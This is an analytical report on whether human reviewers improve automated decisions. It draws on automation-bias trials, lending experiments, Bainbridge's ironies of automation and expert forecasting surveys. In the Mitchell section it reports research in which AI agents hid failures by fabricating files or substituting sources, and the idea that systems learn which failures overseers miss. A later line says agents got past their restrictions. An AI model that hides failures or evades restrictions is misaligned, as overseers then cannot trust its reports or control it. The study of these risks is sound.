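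The prediction that failing systems will be shut down hasn't come true. Nobody can order a system off the market for breaching Article 14 before December 2027, when the article starts to apply. The EU's AI Office has the power to impose fines and to withdraw or recall systems it supervises, which include products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. National authorities remain responsible for most other systems, including those at banks.

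The EU has also banned some uses of AI outright since February 2025, but that is different from stopping a particular system because its overseers can't do their job. Courts can sometimes stop a system without an AI law. In 2020, two years before Rotenberg made his forecast, a court in The Hague halted SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud, because the legislation behind it violated the right to private life.

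European regulators seem likely to shut down some systems for poor human oversight by 2032, given these powers and more than four years to use them. They seem unlikely to shut down failing systems routinely, because many older systems will be exempt, most providers will assess themselves, and an authority that finds a fault will usually order a correction or impose a fine before it takes a product off the market.

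## Does a human reviewer change the outcome?

A forecast that people will stay involved in automated decisions can be technically correct even if they never change a decision. For example, a loan officer might accept all 200 of the software's proposals each day. Some respondents to the 2022 canvassing expected people to end up in roughly this position, and blamed habit and inattention more than powerful companies.

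### The argument from convenience

Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of military technology, told Pew Research Center that people "become pretty lazy when it comes to being vigilant over the technology". She was referring to decades of research on how people work with machines. Roff thought users trust these systems too much and don't notice when they need to be more involved, because people find it hard to "think like" the systems and most users don't care how they work.

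Paul Jones expected people to leave a search engine's defaults alone, and thought that least effort predicts behaviour well. He said that people who searched CD-ROM databases in the 1990s learned to write careful queries, but now say a few words to a smart speaker and mostly accept the results. He added that people trust automation more each time it gives them a result they like.

Accepting a recommendation without checking it is often reasonable. Someone who never checks a film recommendation risks a dull evening, and checking would take more effort than it is worth. Not checking becomes worrying when mistakes are serious or harm someone else, as they do at the imaginary lender. But the lender pays its officers to check, so they may be more careful than someone choosing a film.

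### Doctors with wrong advice

One way to measure automation bias is to count how often a person first judges a case correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, recommends this measure because it leaves out cases the person would have got wrong anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that people also overlook problems that a system fails to flag. The measure misses these errors because the system gives no wrong answer for the person to switch to.

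*Augmentation or erosion* reviews a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

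Experience helped, but even the experts got more than half of these cases wrong. Only part of the drop is automation bias, because correct suggestions also help people with cases they would otherwise miss. After the first ten, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep using software that inaccurate.

A more recent trial, run between June and August 2025, tested whether training solves the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. About 70% of each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

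The doctors who received flawed advice in half of their cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. Because the advice in their remaining cases was sound, the flawed advice probably lowered scores by about twice the average gap in the cases where it appeared, or nearly 30 points for the top diagnosis.

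The trial shows that trained doctors often follow bad advice even when they are free to ignore it. Every doctor in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so the results don't show that they would have done better without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did make this comparison. Correct advice helped them enormously, but incorrect advice pushed their accuracy below what they achieved unaided. The review also notes that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to check.

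### Lenders and recruiters who ignored the advice

The experiment closest to the imaginary lender had almost the opposite result. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human overseers prevent software from discriminating. It worked as follows:

1. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for doing a job. They also received a loan of 100 points, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back.
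2. The researchers trained software to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. A "fair" version left those characteristics out.
3. That summer, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third had no software, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic version. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose did well.

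The researchers told the people using the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Those people were still just as likely to follow its advice as people using the fair version.

The professionals didn't follow either version of the software much. Even when the software's recommendation was strongest, they chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's short summary, reports that overseers were just as likely to follow advice from either kind of AI but omits the 55%, so a reader could easily assume that the professionals did whatever the software recommended.

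Ignoring the software appears to have cost them money. The table gives the average result per chosen applicant.

| | Generic software | Fair software | No software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid to lenders on a loan of 100 | 110 | 107 | 109 |
| Points if lenders had followed the software | 120 | 115 | – |
| Sums completed by the people recruiters hired | 60 | 60 | 59 |
| Sums if recruiters had followed the software | 65 | 61 | – |

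Without software, the professionals did no better than chance, and the software didn't improve their results. The gap between 110 and 120 is probably exaggerated because the researchers never tested the software on a separate group of applicants, which they acknowledge may make the software look more reliable than it was.

The software still changed who was chosen. Professionals without it tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair version and became a preference for men with the generic version, which also led to discrimination against Italians. Overseers who mostly ignored the advice still passed on its bias, because small shifts in the same direction add up over thousands of choices.

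In their conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. In interviews afterwards, participants said they were better than AI at judging individual cases and "soft" qualities. They also complained that nobody told them whether their choices had turned out well.

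The experiment is a limited guide to real lending. The professionals chose between strangers from six characteristics, without payslips or bank statements, and earned only a few euros. A loan officer with a full file might have had better reasons to overrule the software.

Roff's forecast therefore fits the doctors better than the lenders. The doctors accepted too much bad advice while the lenders rejected too much good advice, but both groups had trouble telling good advice from bad.

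### When review adds mistakes

A reviewer who rejects good advice can turn a right decision into a wrong one. Suppose the imaginary lender's software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 40% of the wrong ones, which removes 40 mistakes, but she also overturns 5% of the 900 right ones, which adds 45. The lender ends up with 105 wrong decisions instead of 100.

In general, let *e* be the share of decisions the software gets wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right decisions that she overturns. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if:

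*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

A reviewer reduces the total number of mistakes only if she removes more than she adds. If 10% of the automated decisions are wrong, she has to be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. A reviewer who is only eight times as likely adds more mistakes than she removes.

The condition gets harder to meet as the software improves. This table keeps the same reviewer and changes only the software.

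| Wrong decisions before review | Mistakes she corrects | Right decisions she overturns | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 in 1,000 | 120 | 35 | 215 |
| 100 in 1,000 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| 20 in 1,000 | 8 | 49 | 61 |

The reviewer helps a lot when the software is bad, but triples the number of mistakes when it is good. When the software gets about one decision in nine wrong, the review doesn't change the total number of mistakes. A lender that keeps the same review process while its software improves can therefore make its decisions worse, even if nobody becomes careless.

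A reviewer who accepts every decision leaves the lender with 100 mistakes, compared with 105 for the moderately careful reviewer. If the lender's only aim is fewer mistakes, accepting everything is the better of the two, though the lender is then paying a reviewer who changes nothing. A reviewer who overturned 45% of decisions at random would leave 460 mistakes.

In other words, more than half of the decisions she overturns must have been wrong. In the example, she overturns 85, and only 40 of those were wrong. A lender could check this by having a second officer reread a sample of overturned files without knowing what the software or the first officer decided.

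The value of review depends on how much each mistake costs as well as how many there are. Suppose a reviewer corrects 40 mistaken refusals that would each have cost an applicant £1,000, but adds 45 mistaken loans that will each cost the lender £500. Review then prevents £40,000 of harm and causes £22,500, so it is worthwhile even though the number of mistakes rises.

The calculation also assumes that somebody knows the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the right answer is often unclear when the question is fairness. If a recruiter rejects the software's ranking because she thinks it treats women unfairly, and the supplier defines fairness differently, nobody can say whether she corrected a mistake or made one until she and the supplier agree on a definition.

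According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, people sometimes introduce errors into outputs that were accurate or fair, and people working with AI rarely do better than the AI alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better when people alone outperformed the AI.

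*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials of doctors with AI help. In the first, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve diagnosis. In the second, it improved doctors' scores on patient-care tasks. In the third, from 2026, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. In the second and third trials, doctors using AI didn't clearly do better than the AI alone. AI may therefore be useful as an adviser to doctors even if doctors add little as its overseers.

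### Why better automation makes oversight harder

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the underlying problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, using examples such as factories and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, but they still rely on people for the parts they can't automate. The operator then has to watch a machine that nearly always works and take over when it fails.

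People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Even highly motivated people can't concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens, and research cited by Bainbridge put the limit at about half an hour. People also lose skills they no longer practise, but when the machine fails, the situation is probably unusual, so the operator needs more skill than before. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or by weighing more information, the person can't check in real time that each one is right.

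The lender's officers would have this problem if the software improved enough. If it got one decision in 1,000 wrong, an officer who approved 200 proposals a day would see about one mistake a week. She would have to read the other 999 with the same care to find it.

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's reasoning to AI agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", by which they mean that using agents weakens the abilities a person needs to supervise them. As an agent does more of the work, its user practises the task less and gathers less evidence herself, so she understands the agent's work less well and has to rely more on shortcuts.

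In one study they cite, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed automated tests. Both shortcuts save time and usually work, but an agent can depart from its plan, and a test finds only the faults its author thought of.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on signs of user approval. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training can reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans. Later users are then less likely to look closely, so their approval carries even less information. A system might also learn which failures people are unlikely to notice. The paper cites research in which agents hid failures from their users by fabricating files or substituting other sources for ones they couldn't open.

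The paper reviews existing research and reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence comes from related subjects. For example, one study it cites found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is very different from supervising an agent. A better study would test how many of an agent's mistakes the same people catch before and after six months of using it. The claim that oversight degrades the overseer is therefore plausible but unproven, although much more evidence supports Bainbridge's more modest claim about lost practice.

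Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions and asks the user to authorise them. The difference is real, and following a plan with many steps is harder than judging one document, but this doesn't show that people can't adapt. Pilots, for example, practise emergencies in simulators because flying rarely gives them the chance, which is close to what Bainbridge recommended.

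They also doubt that better explanations would solve the problem. They agree that better tools are necessary, but point out that users rarely study explanations in detail, and that a wrong explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. One of the studies in *AI Consilium* supports this, finding that biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

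### Where review improves results

Human review sometimes works very well. The Parliament Magazine mentions people who took over when their self-driving car was in danger, and child welfare staff who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. The article places the staff in the UK, but the best-known study of this kind is from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault caused a risk-scoring tool to show some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff deciding which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault.

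The staff in Allegheny County had information besides the score, including what the caller had told them and the family's records. This probably explains much of the difference from the Joint Research Centre's experiment, where overseers saw only the characteristics the software had used. A reviewer with the same information can outperform the software only by using that information better, which is hard if the software is good.

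Independent information isn't always enough, since the radiologists could see the mammograms and still followed wrong suggestions. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists did much better. They made 5,264 diagnoses with the help of AI, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them. Of those 120 cases, 12 (10%) met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Diagnoses improved more often than they got worse.

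The pathologists' software was wrong about 2% of the time, compared with 30% in the main part of the mammogram study, so even complete trust in it would have done limited harm. Someone who accepted every prediction would have been right 97.7% of the time, and a reviewer would have to be right more often than that to improve on the software.

Researchers have reduced automation bias. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a green, amber or red light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

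The lights gave doctors a second opinion and showed them where to look more carefully. But the method depends on the other models catching the mistake. If they all make the same mistake, the light will be green and the doctor may be more confident in the wrong answer.

Results from ordinary clinics are harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes PreA, a chatbot that prepared information for specialists before they saw patients. The researchers couldn't reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who didn't, which they regard as strong evidence that doctors weren't simply copying it. This is encouraging, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually wrote what the doctors would have written themselves. The comparison also doesn't show how many of the chatbot's mistakes doctors caught.

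Besides independent information, successful review seems to depend on time, authority and feedback, though the evidence for each varies.

- **Time.** Doctors who scored higher on patient-care tasks with GPT-4 also took longer. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that research on time pressure is inconclusive and may depend on the task. But an officer with 30 seconds per file can't read the payslips, however diligent she is.
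- **Authority.** The bankers and recruiters whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer rules on when they could overrule the software.
- **Feedback.** A driver sees straight away that the car is heading for a wall. A loan officer may never learn that an applicant she refused would have repaid. Practice alone doesn't fix this. The Parliament Magazine also describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

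Some of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose would improve these conditions. A reviewer can record her own decision before she sees the software's. She can regularly decide some cases without it, which keeps her skills up. Managers can plant known errors to see whether she catches them, and move her to other work or give her a break when she starts missing them. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance.

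Suppose such changes let the lender's reviewer correct 60% of wrong decisions and overturn only 2% of right ones. The 100 mistakes would fall to 58. These figures are also invented, but they show that a small drop in the share of right decisions overturned can matter about as much as a large rise in the share of mistakes caught. Of the errors removed, 20 come from catching 20 more mistakes in every 100 and 27 from overturning three fewer right decisions in every 100.

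### Who takes the blame

Ben Green, a researcher on government and technology, used this kind of evidence to criticize public policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to do things that research suggests they can't, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's mistakes. He also found that the policies make it seem safe for governments to use algorithms they perhaps shouldn't use at all.

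The second fault is more serious because a promise of human review can cause harm. If a welfare office's software is too inaccurate to use alone, the office may get permission to use it by promising that an official will check each result. If the official catches few mistakes, claimants are worse off than they would have been without the promise or the software.

Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, then submit both to public review. Walter (2023) gave similar advice on the EU's AI Act, saying that people should monitor AI only in settings where human monitoring has been proven to prevent harm. Requiring such evidence is stricter than the legal duties to provide a reviewer described earlier.

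One objection is that human reviewers can do more than catch mistakes. A refused applicant may want to explain herself to someone who can listen, and an official who sees many cases may notice a pattern and report it. Green's evidence is mainly about accuracy, so it doesn't show that these uses are worthless. But a government that wants reviewers to do these things should say so, because that is a different job from approving 200 proposals a day.

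Green also worried that oversight policies let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had described how this happens in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but in Elish's "moral crumple zone" the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots reacted wrongly and stalled the aircraft. Public accounts often focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish argued that automation had contributed by leaving pilots with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, the loss of skill Bainbridge had warned about.

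A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her more than five seconds before the crash but failed to identify her correctly. The safety operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

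The operator could have watched the road and braked. But Uber had given one person the task of watching a road for hours while the car drove itself, and Bainbridge had explained 35 years earlier why people do this badly. Uber can be at fault for relying on her to keep watching even if she was also at fault for looking away, but the criminal case punished only her.

Lending decisions rarely end in a criminal trial, but the lender's officers are in a similar position. If five of them share the 1,000 decisions and perform like the reviewer in the first example, each signs 21 wrong decisions a day. In nine of these he overturned a correct proposal from the software, and in the other 12 he missed its mistake. When a refused applicant complains, the supplier can say its software only made a proposal, and the lender can say an officer made the final decision. Whether the officer deserves the blame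 depends on conditions the lender controls, such as how long he had for the file, whether he could see the payslips, and what happened the last time he overruled the software.

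## How are such forecasts made, and how have earlier ones turned out?

Because researchers knew the right answers, they could measure how well doctors and lenders reviewed automated advice. Forecasts must also be checked against a right answer, and whether one will ever exist depends largely on how the organisers worded the question.

### Four ways to ask experts about the future

Suppose someone wants to know how many loan refusals will be issued in 2035 without a person checking them. She could invite experts to vote and write essays, as in the 2022 canvassing. This is cheap, and the essays may contain arguments she hadn't thought of, but the votes would show only how many respondents favoured each answer.

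She could also run a Delphi study, a method that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. The same experts answer the same question several times. In the first round, 20 experts might give estimates between 20% and 95%. The organiser sends everyone the median and the reasons, without names, and asks for new estimates. By the third round, the range might be 50% to 75%. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group. However, the range would also narrow if the people at the extremes got tired of defending themselves, so final agreement doesn't show that the group is right.

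Members of a probability panel give numerical forecasts that can be checked later. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. More than 300 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy answer regular surveys, along with "superforecasters", who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

LEAP's early questions were mostly about capabilities and adoption. The one closest to delegated decisions was about driverless cars, which the median expert expected to provide about 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from well under 1% in late 2024. A driverless car makes many decisions on each trip that no passenger approves, but some operators have remote staff who can advise a car when it gets stuck. The number of trips is therefore a poor measure of how much oversight remains. A similar question about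 decisions on loans or benefits would be more useful here.

Scenarios such as *AI 2027* describe step by step how events could unfold. They can reveal weak points that averaging estimates would not. But adding detail makes a scenario less likely, even though it also makes it more vivid. A scenario with five steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, has only a 33% chance of happening.

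| Method | What participants do | What it produces | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canvassing | Vote and write essays | Arguments and a count of votes | How likely the outcome is, or what other experts think |
| Delphi study | Estimate, read each other's reasons, estimate again | A narrower range of estimates, with reasons | Whether evidence or conformity narrowed the range |
| Probability panel | State the chance of a defined event by a set date | Forecasts that someone can score | Anything about outcomes that nobody measures |
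| Scenario | Describe how events could unfold | Warning signs and problems to prepare for | How likely the story is |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models mostly drafted under human direction, recommends treating forecasts more like scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. The review also points out that a government can't tell from a 20% chance alone whether any particular action would change it, and suggests asking conditional questions instead. For example, experts could estimate the share of unchecked refusals in 2035 if Parliament requires a human reviewer, and again if it doesn't. The gap between the two estimates would show how much difference they expect the law to make.

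### A vote share is not a probability

Suppose 100 experts each think there is a 52% chance that most loan refusals in 2035 will go out unchecked. If they have to answer yes or no, all 100 will say yes. The headline would be "100% of experts expect unchecked refusals", although each of them thinks it is only slightly more likely than not.

The same problem affects the 56% from 2022. If each respondent voted for the side they thought more likely, the "no" voters gave "no" a chance of at least 50% and the "yes" voters gave it at most 50%. The average could be as low as 28%, if the "no" voters were all barely leaning and the "yes" voters were all certain:

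0.56 × 50% + 0.44 × 0% = 28%

If the "no" voters were all certain and the "yes" voters barely favored "yes", the average probability of "no" would be 78%. In general, when a share *v* of a group votes for an outcome, the group's average probability for that outcome can be anywhere from *v*/2 to (1 + *v*)/2. A group could therefore vote "no" by a clear majority and still, on average, think "no" unlikely.

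### How to score a probability

The most common measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better.

A forecaster who gave unchecked refusals a 70% chance of becoming the norm would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if they did and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if they didn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so a forecaster whose average score is higher than that would have done better by answering 50% every time.

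Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely and says so expects a score of 0.21 (a 70% chance of 0.09 and a 30% chance of 0.49). If she says 100% to sound confident, she expects a worse score of 0.30. Scoring forecasts this way would also discourage people from reporting what they hope for, as some respondents seem to have done in 2022.

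One forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because an event with a 30% chance will sometimes happen. Judging her skill takes many forecasts, enough to check whether about 70% of the events she called 70% likely happened. The RAND review lists the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the main weaknesses of predictions about artificial general intelligence. Forecasts about human oversight have the same weakness, and most of them don't give probabilities.

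### What Pew and Elon asked in 2006

The closest earlier forecast comes from the same series as the 2022 question. *The Future of the Internet II* (Anderson and Rainie, 2006) reported how 742 people responded to seven statements about life in 2020. According to one, "intelligent agents and distributed control" would remove people from activities such as surveillance and security so completely that technology would escape human control, and nobody would notice the resulting dangers until it was too late to reverse them. Of the respondents, 42% agreed, 54% disagreed and 4% didn't answer.

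The survey was opt-in, like its successors, and respondents could pass the invitation to colleagues. More than half of the respondents had been online before 1993, so the sample included many people who had helped build the internet or been among its first users.

Anderson and Rainie's summary of the result was that most respondents thought humans would remain in charge of technology until 2020. This slightly overstates the vote, because someone who expected people to lose control but notice straight away would also have disagreed with the statement. The organisers acknowledged in the web summary, Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet II*, that many respondents accepted one part of a statement and rejected another.

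The written answers show that two people with nearly the same expectations could easily have voted on opposite sides. According to Pew Research Center's *Scenario Three* (2006), many engineers and computer scientists objected to the words "impossible to reverse", while many sociologists, government workers and network policymakers took parts of the statement seriously. Glenn Ricart, a trustee of the Internet Society, expected surveillance to be almost completely automated and expected some loss of life, but didn't believe the effects would be irreversible. Mark Gaved of the Open University agreed with the statement but added that it was "not a doomsday scenario".

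As with the later rounds, the rise from 42% to 56% doesn't show that experts had become more worried. The 2006 statement described a disaster, while the 2022 question was only about whether control would be easy. Technology developers and business people made up 23% of the respondents in 2006 and 12% of those who named a main interest in 2022. If developers are more inclined to think they can control what they build, their smaller share in 2022 could account for some of the difference.

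### Grading the 2006 statement

The statement contains at least six claims, which fare very differently against the world of 2020.

| Claim about 2020 | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Software has removed people completely from some key activities | In Australia, welfare software sent out debt notices without an official checking each one. Police usually still decided whether to act on a face-recognition match. | Partly true |
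| The technology is beyond human control | Governments and companies could still switch off the systems that caused trouble. | False for owners, closer to true for the people affected |
| It creates dangers and dependencies | Wrong debt notices, aircraft crashes and reliance on automated moderation. | True, but almost any technology would pass |
| People don't recognise the dangers in time | Claimants noticed the wrong debts within months. Airlines and pilots learned of a fatal flaw in an aircraft's software only after a crash. | Mixed |
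| Nobody can reverse them | People reversed the best-known cases, sometimes after years. | False for known cases |
| Change keeps accelerating along a "J-curve" | The computing power used to train the largest AI models grew faster in the 2010s. US productivity growth slowed. | Depends on what one measures |

The Australian case, known as Robodebt, comes closest to what the 42% feared. From 2016, software estimated people's fortnightly income from annual tax records and demanded repayment of benefits. Officials had previously checked income discrepancies themselves. Many of the debts were wrong because the software spread annual income evenly across the year, even for people who had worked only half of it. Claimants and journalists had exposed the problem by early 2017, but the government kept using the method until November 2019. In May 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million. Although people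 noticed the danger early and the scheme could be reversed, ending it took years because the officials who could stop it didn't want to.

When the pandemic kept YouTube's reviewers at home in 2020, the company let software remove more videos without a human check. It took down about 11 million videos in three months, roughly twice the usual number, and restored about half of those whose owners appealed. By September it was bringing reviewers back.

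Alejandro Pisanty, one of the respondents, mocked the 2006 statement by joking that engineers had better put hydraulic steering back into aeroplanes, according to Pew Research Center. Twelve years later, automatic software on Boeing's 737 MAX repeatedly pushed down the nose of two aircraft because of faulty sensor readings. Pilots could cut the power to the system, but Boeing had left the system out of the flight manual. After the crashes, which killed 346 people, regulators grounded the aircraft until Boeing had changed the software, so the danger was reversible.

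The whole statement is nearly impossible to grade, even after each of its claims has been judged. Together, the claims describe a danger that nobody recognises until it is too late. If such a danger existed in 2020, a grader that year would not have known about it. She could confirm the statement only by finding an example that people had recently discovered and could no longer undo, and failing to find one would prove very little.

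The best candidate is probably the software that chooses what people see on social media. No editor approves each item, and few forecasters in 2006 foresaw the problem. The futurist Jamais Cascio said in 2020 that he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion. The writer Nicholas Carr argued that once a technology is deeply embedded in a society, as he thought the internet was, changing course becomes very difficult or even impossible. But he also thought people could still make some useful changes, so even his claim is weaker than the statement.

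The 54% who disagreed did better on a strict reading, because no clear case from 2020 fits every part. On a looser reading, the 42% who agreed saw real problems coming, even if the version they agreed with was exaggerated. Seth Finkelstein, a programmer, dismissed the idea in 2006 as a bogeyman that is always about 20 years away. In 2026, OpenAI paused training because its agents had got past their restrictions, so a grader might judge some of the claims differently today.

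The written answers also contain claims that anyone can check. Michael Dahan, a professor in Israel, wrongly predicted that before 2020 every newborn in industrialised countries would receive an implanted identification chip. Four years before the Flash Crash, Henry Potts of University College London thought automated systems such as stock-trading software could have "unexpected and unwanted effects".

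Arent Greve, a Norwegian professor, guessed that there was about a 30% chance that "such systems develop", in a milder form than the statement described. His Brier score is 0.09 if they didn't develop and 0.49 if they did, but nobody can say which score applies because he didn't define the milder form.

### The review that left the question out

At the end of 2020, *Predicting the Internet*, by Emily Vogels of Pew and the two organisers of the series, Rainie and Anderson, looked back at eight predictions about that year. It mentions that the 2005–06 survey asked whether humans could control technology, but that prediction isn't among the eight.

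Their review is still the best available check on the series. The table shows five of the predictions.

| Survey | Statement about 2020 | Answers | What Vogels and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | Anyone, anywhere can get very cheap mobile communications | 56% agreed | 93% of people had at least 3G coverage, but a gigabyte cost $0.88 in one African country and $75.20 in another |
| 2005–06 | English is so indispensable online that it displaces some languages | 57% disagreed | Many languages thrived online, though 61% of websites used English |
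| 2007–08 | The internet has made people much more tolerant | 56% disagreed | More than 1,000 hate groups were active in the US in early 2019 |
| 2009–10 | Online cooperation makes institutions much more efficient and responsive | 72% agreed | Mixed, with most Americans doubting that elected officials respond to them |
| 2011 | Technology companies protect users from governments, or else help governments control them | 51% chose protection, 34% chose control | Neither outcome described the world of 2020 |

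The majority forecast on mobile coverage, shared by 56%, was quite accurate. Coverage depended on falling prices and on companies having a reason to build masts. The majority forecast on institutions was less accurate, although a larger share (72%) had agreed with it. Stephen Downes, who later found three meanings in the 2022 question, had predicted in the 2009–10 round that by 2020 people would be well into replacing industrial-age institutions. He told the reviewers he was surprised how slowly this had happened and extended his forecast by ten years.

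The review doesn't score the forecasts, and the reviewers included people who wrote the original questions. They also let forecasters comment on their own records, and such self-assessments tend to be generous. Louis Nauges, a French technology executive, correctly predicted in 2006 that mobile internet would be dominant. He also predicted that most mobile networks would provide at least one gigabit per second everywhere, and that devices would hold no applications. In 2020, typical mobile speeds were far below that and phones were full of apps. Nauges described his predictions as "reasonably accurate", which would have been harder to claim if the review had given them a Brier score.

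### People who answered in both 2006 and 2022

Several people took part in both surveys, and their answers show how an expert's view of control can change over 16 years.

Marc Rotenberg was among the most worried respondents in 2006, when he warned that "we are constructing architectures of surveillance over which we will lose control", as quoted by Pew Research Center. By 2022 he had come to expect laws with high standards for human oversight, a forecast that has proved more accurate in the EU than elsewhere. He may have become more hopeful, or thought the danger had grown large enough for governments to act.

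Pisanty seems to have moved the other way. He joked about automation in 2006, but later expected citizens in 2035 to have very little influence over how companies and governments use it. He may not have changed his mind, because the 2006 question was about whether humanity could control its machines and his later answer was about which people would control them.

In 2006, Barry Chudakov, a consultant, called the idea of technology beyond human control "an alarmist construct", arguing that people were learning from their mistakes and had time to adapt. In 2022 he told Pew Research Center that most people wouldn't understand by 2035 how much of their thinking they share with machines, because schools would not have changed enough to teach them. His view of technology looks much the same in both answers, but by 2022 he had lost confidence in how fast people learn.

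In 2006, Fred Baker expected people to stay in control because they could always unplug a computer. In 2022 he still expected this, but because customers can abandon a service that makes errors. The second reason applies better to loan software, since an applicant can't unplug the lender's computer.

Douglas Rushkoff, who writes about digital culture, was pessimistic in both 2006 and 2022 but became less hopeful about a remedy. In 2006 he thought society would soon recognise that it needed human intervention. In 2022 he told Pew Research Center that companies would choose to build technology that increases human control only if Western civilisation rewarded "mutual flourishing" instead of profit. He also asked whose key decisions the survey meant, those of six billion climate refugees or those of 200,000 corporate executives.

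Rob Atkinson, president of a US technology think tank, also answered in 2006. He welcomed the prospect that worried others, writing "the more autonomous agents the better" and arguing that automation would raise living standards. Because he addressed whether autonomous systems are desirable, his answer can't be tested as a forecast of human control.

The five people who answered both times are too few to represent either group, and anyone who answers such surveys for 16 years is probably unusual. But their answers suggest that experts apply a general outlook to whatever the organisers ask. None of the five gave a probability in either answer, so nobody can calculate whether they became more accurate.

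### What scored forecasts show

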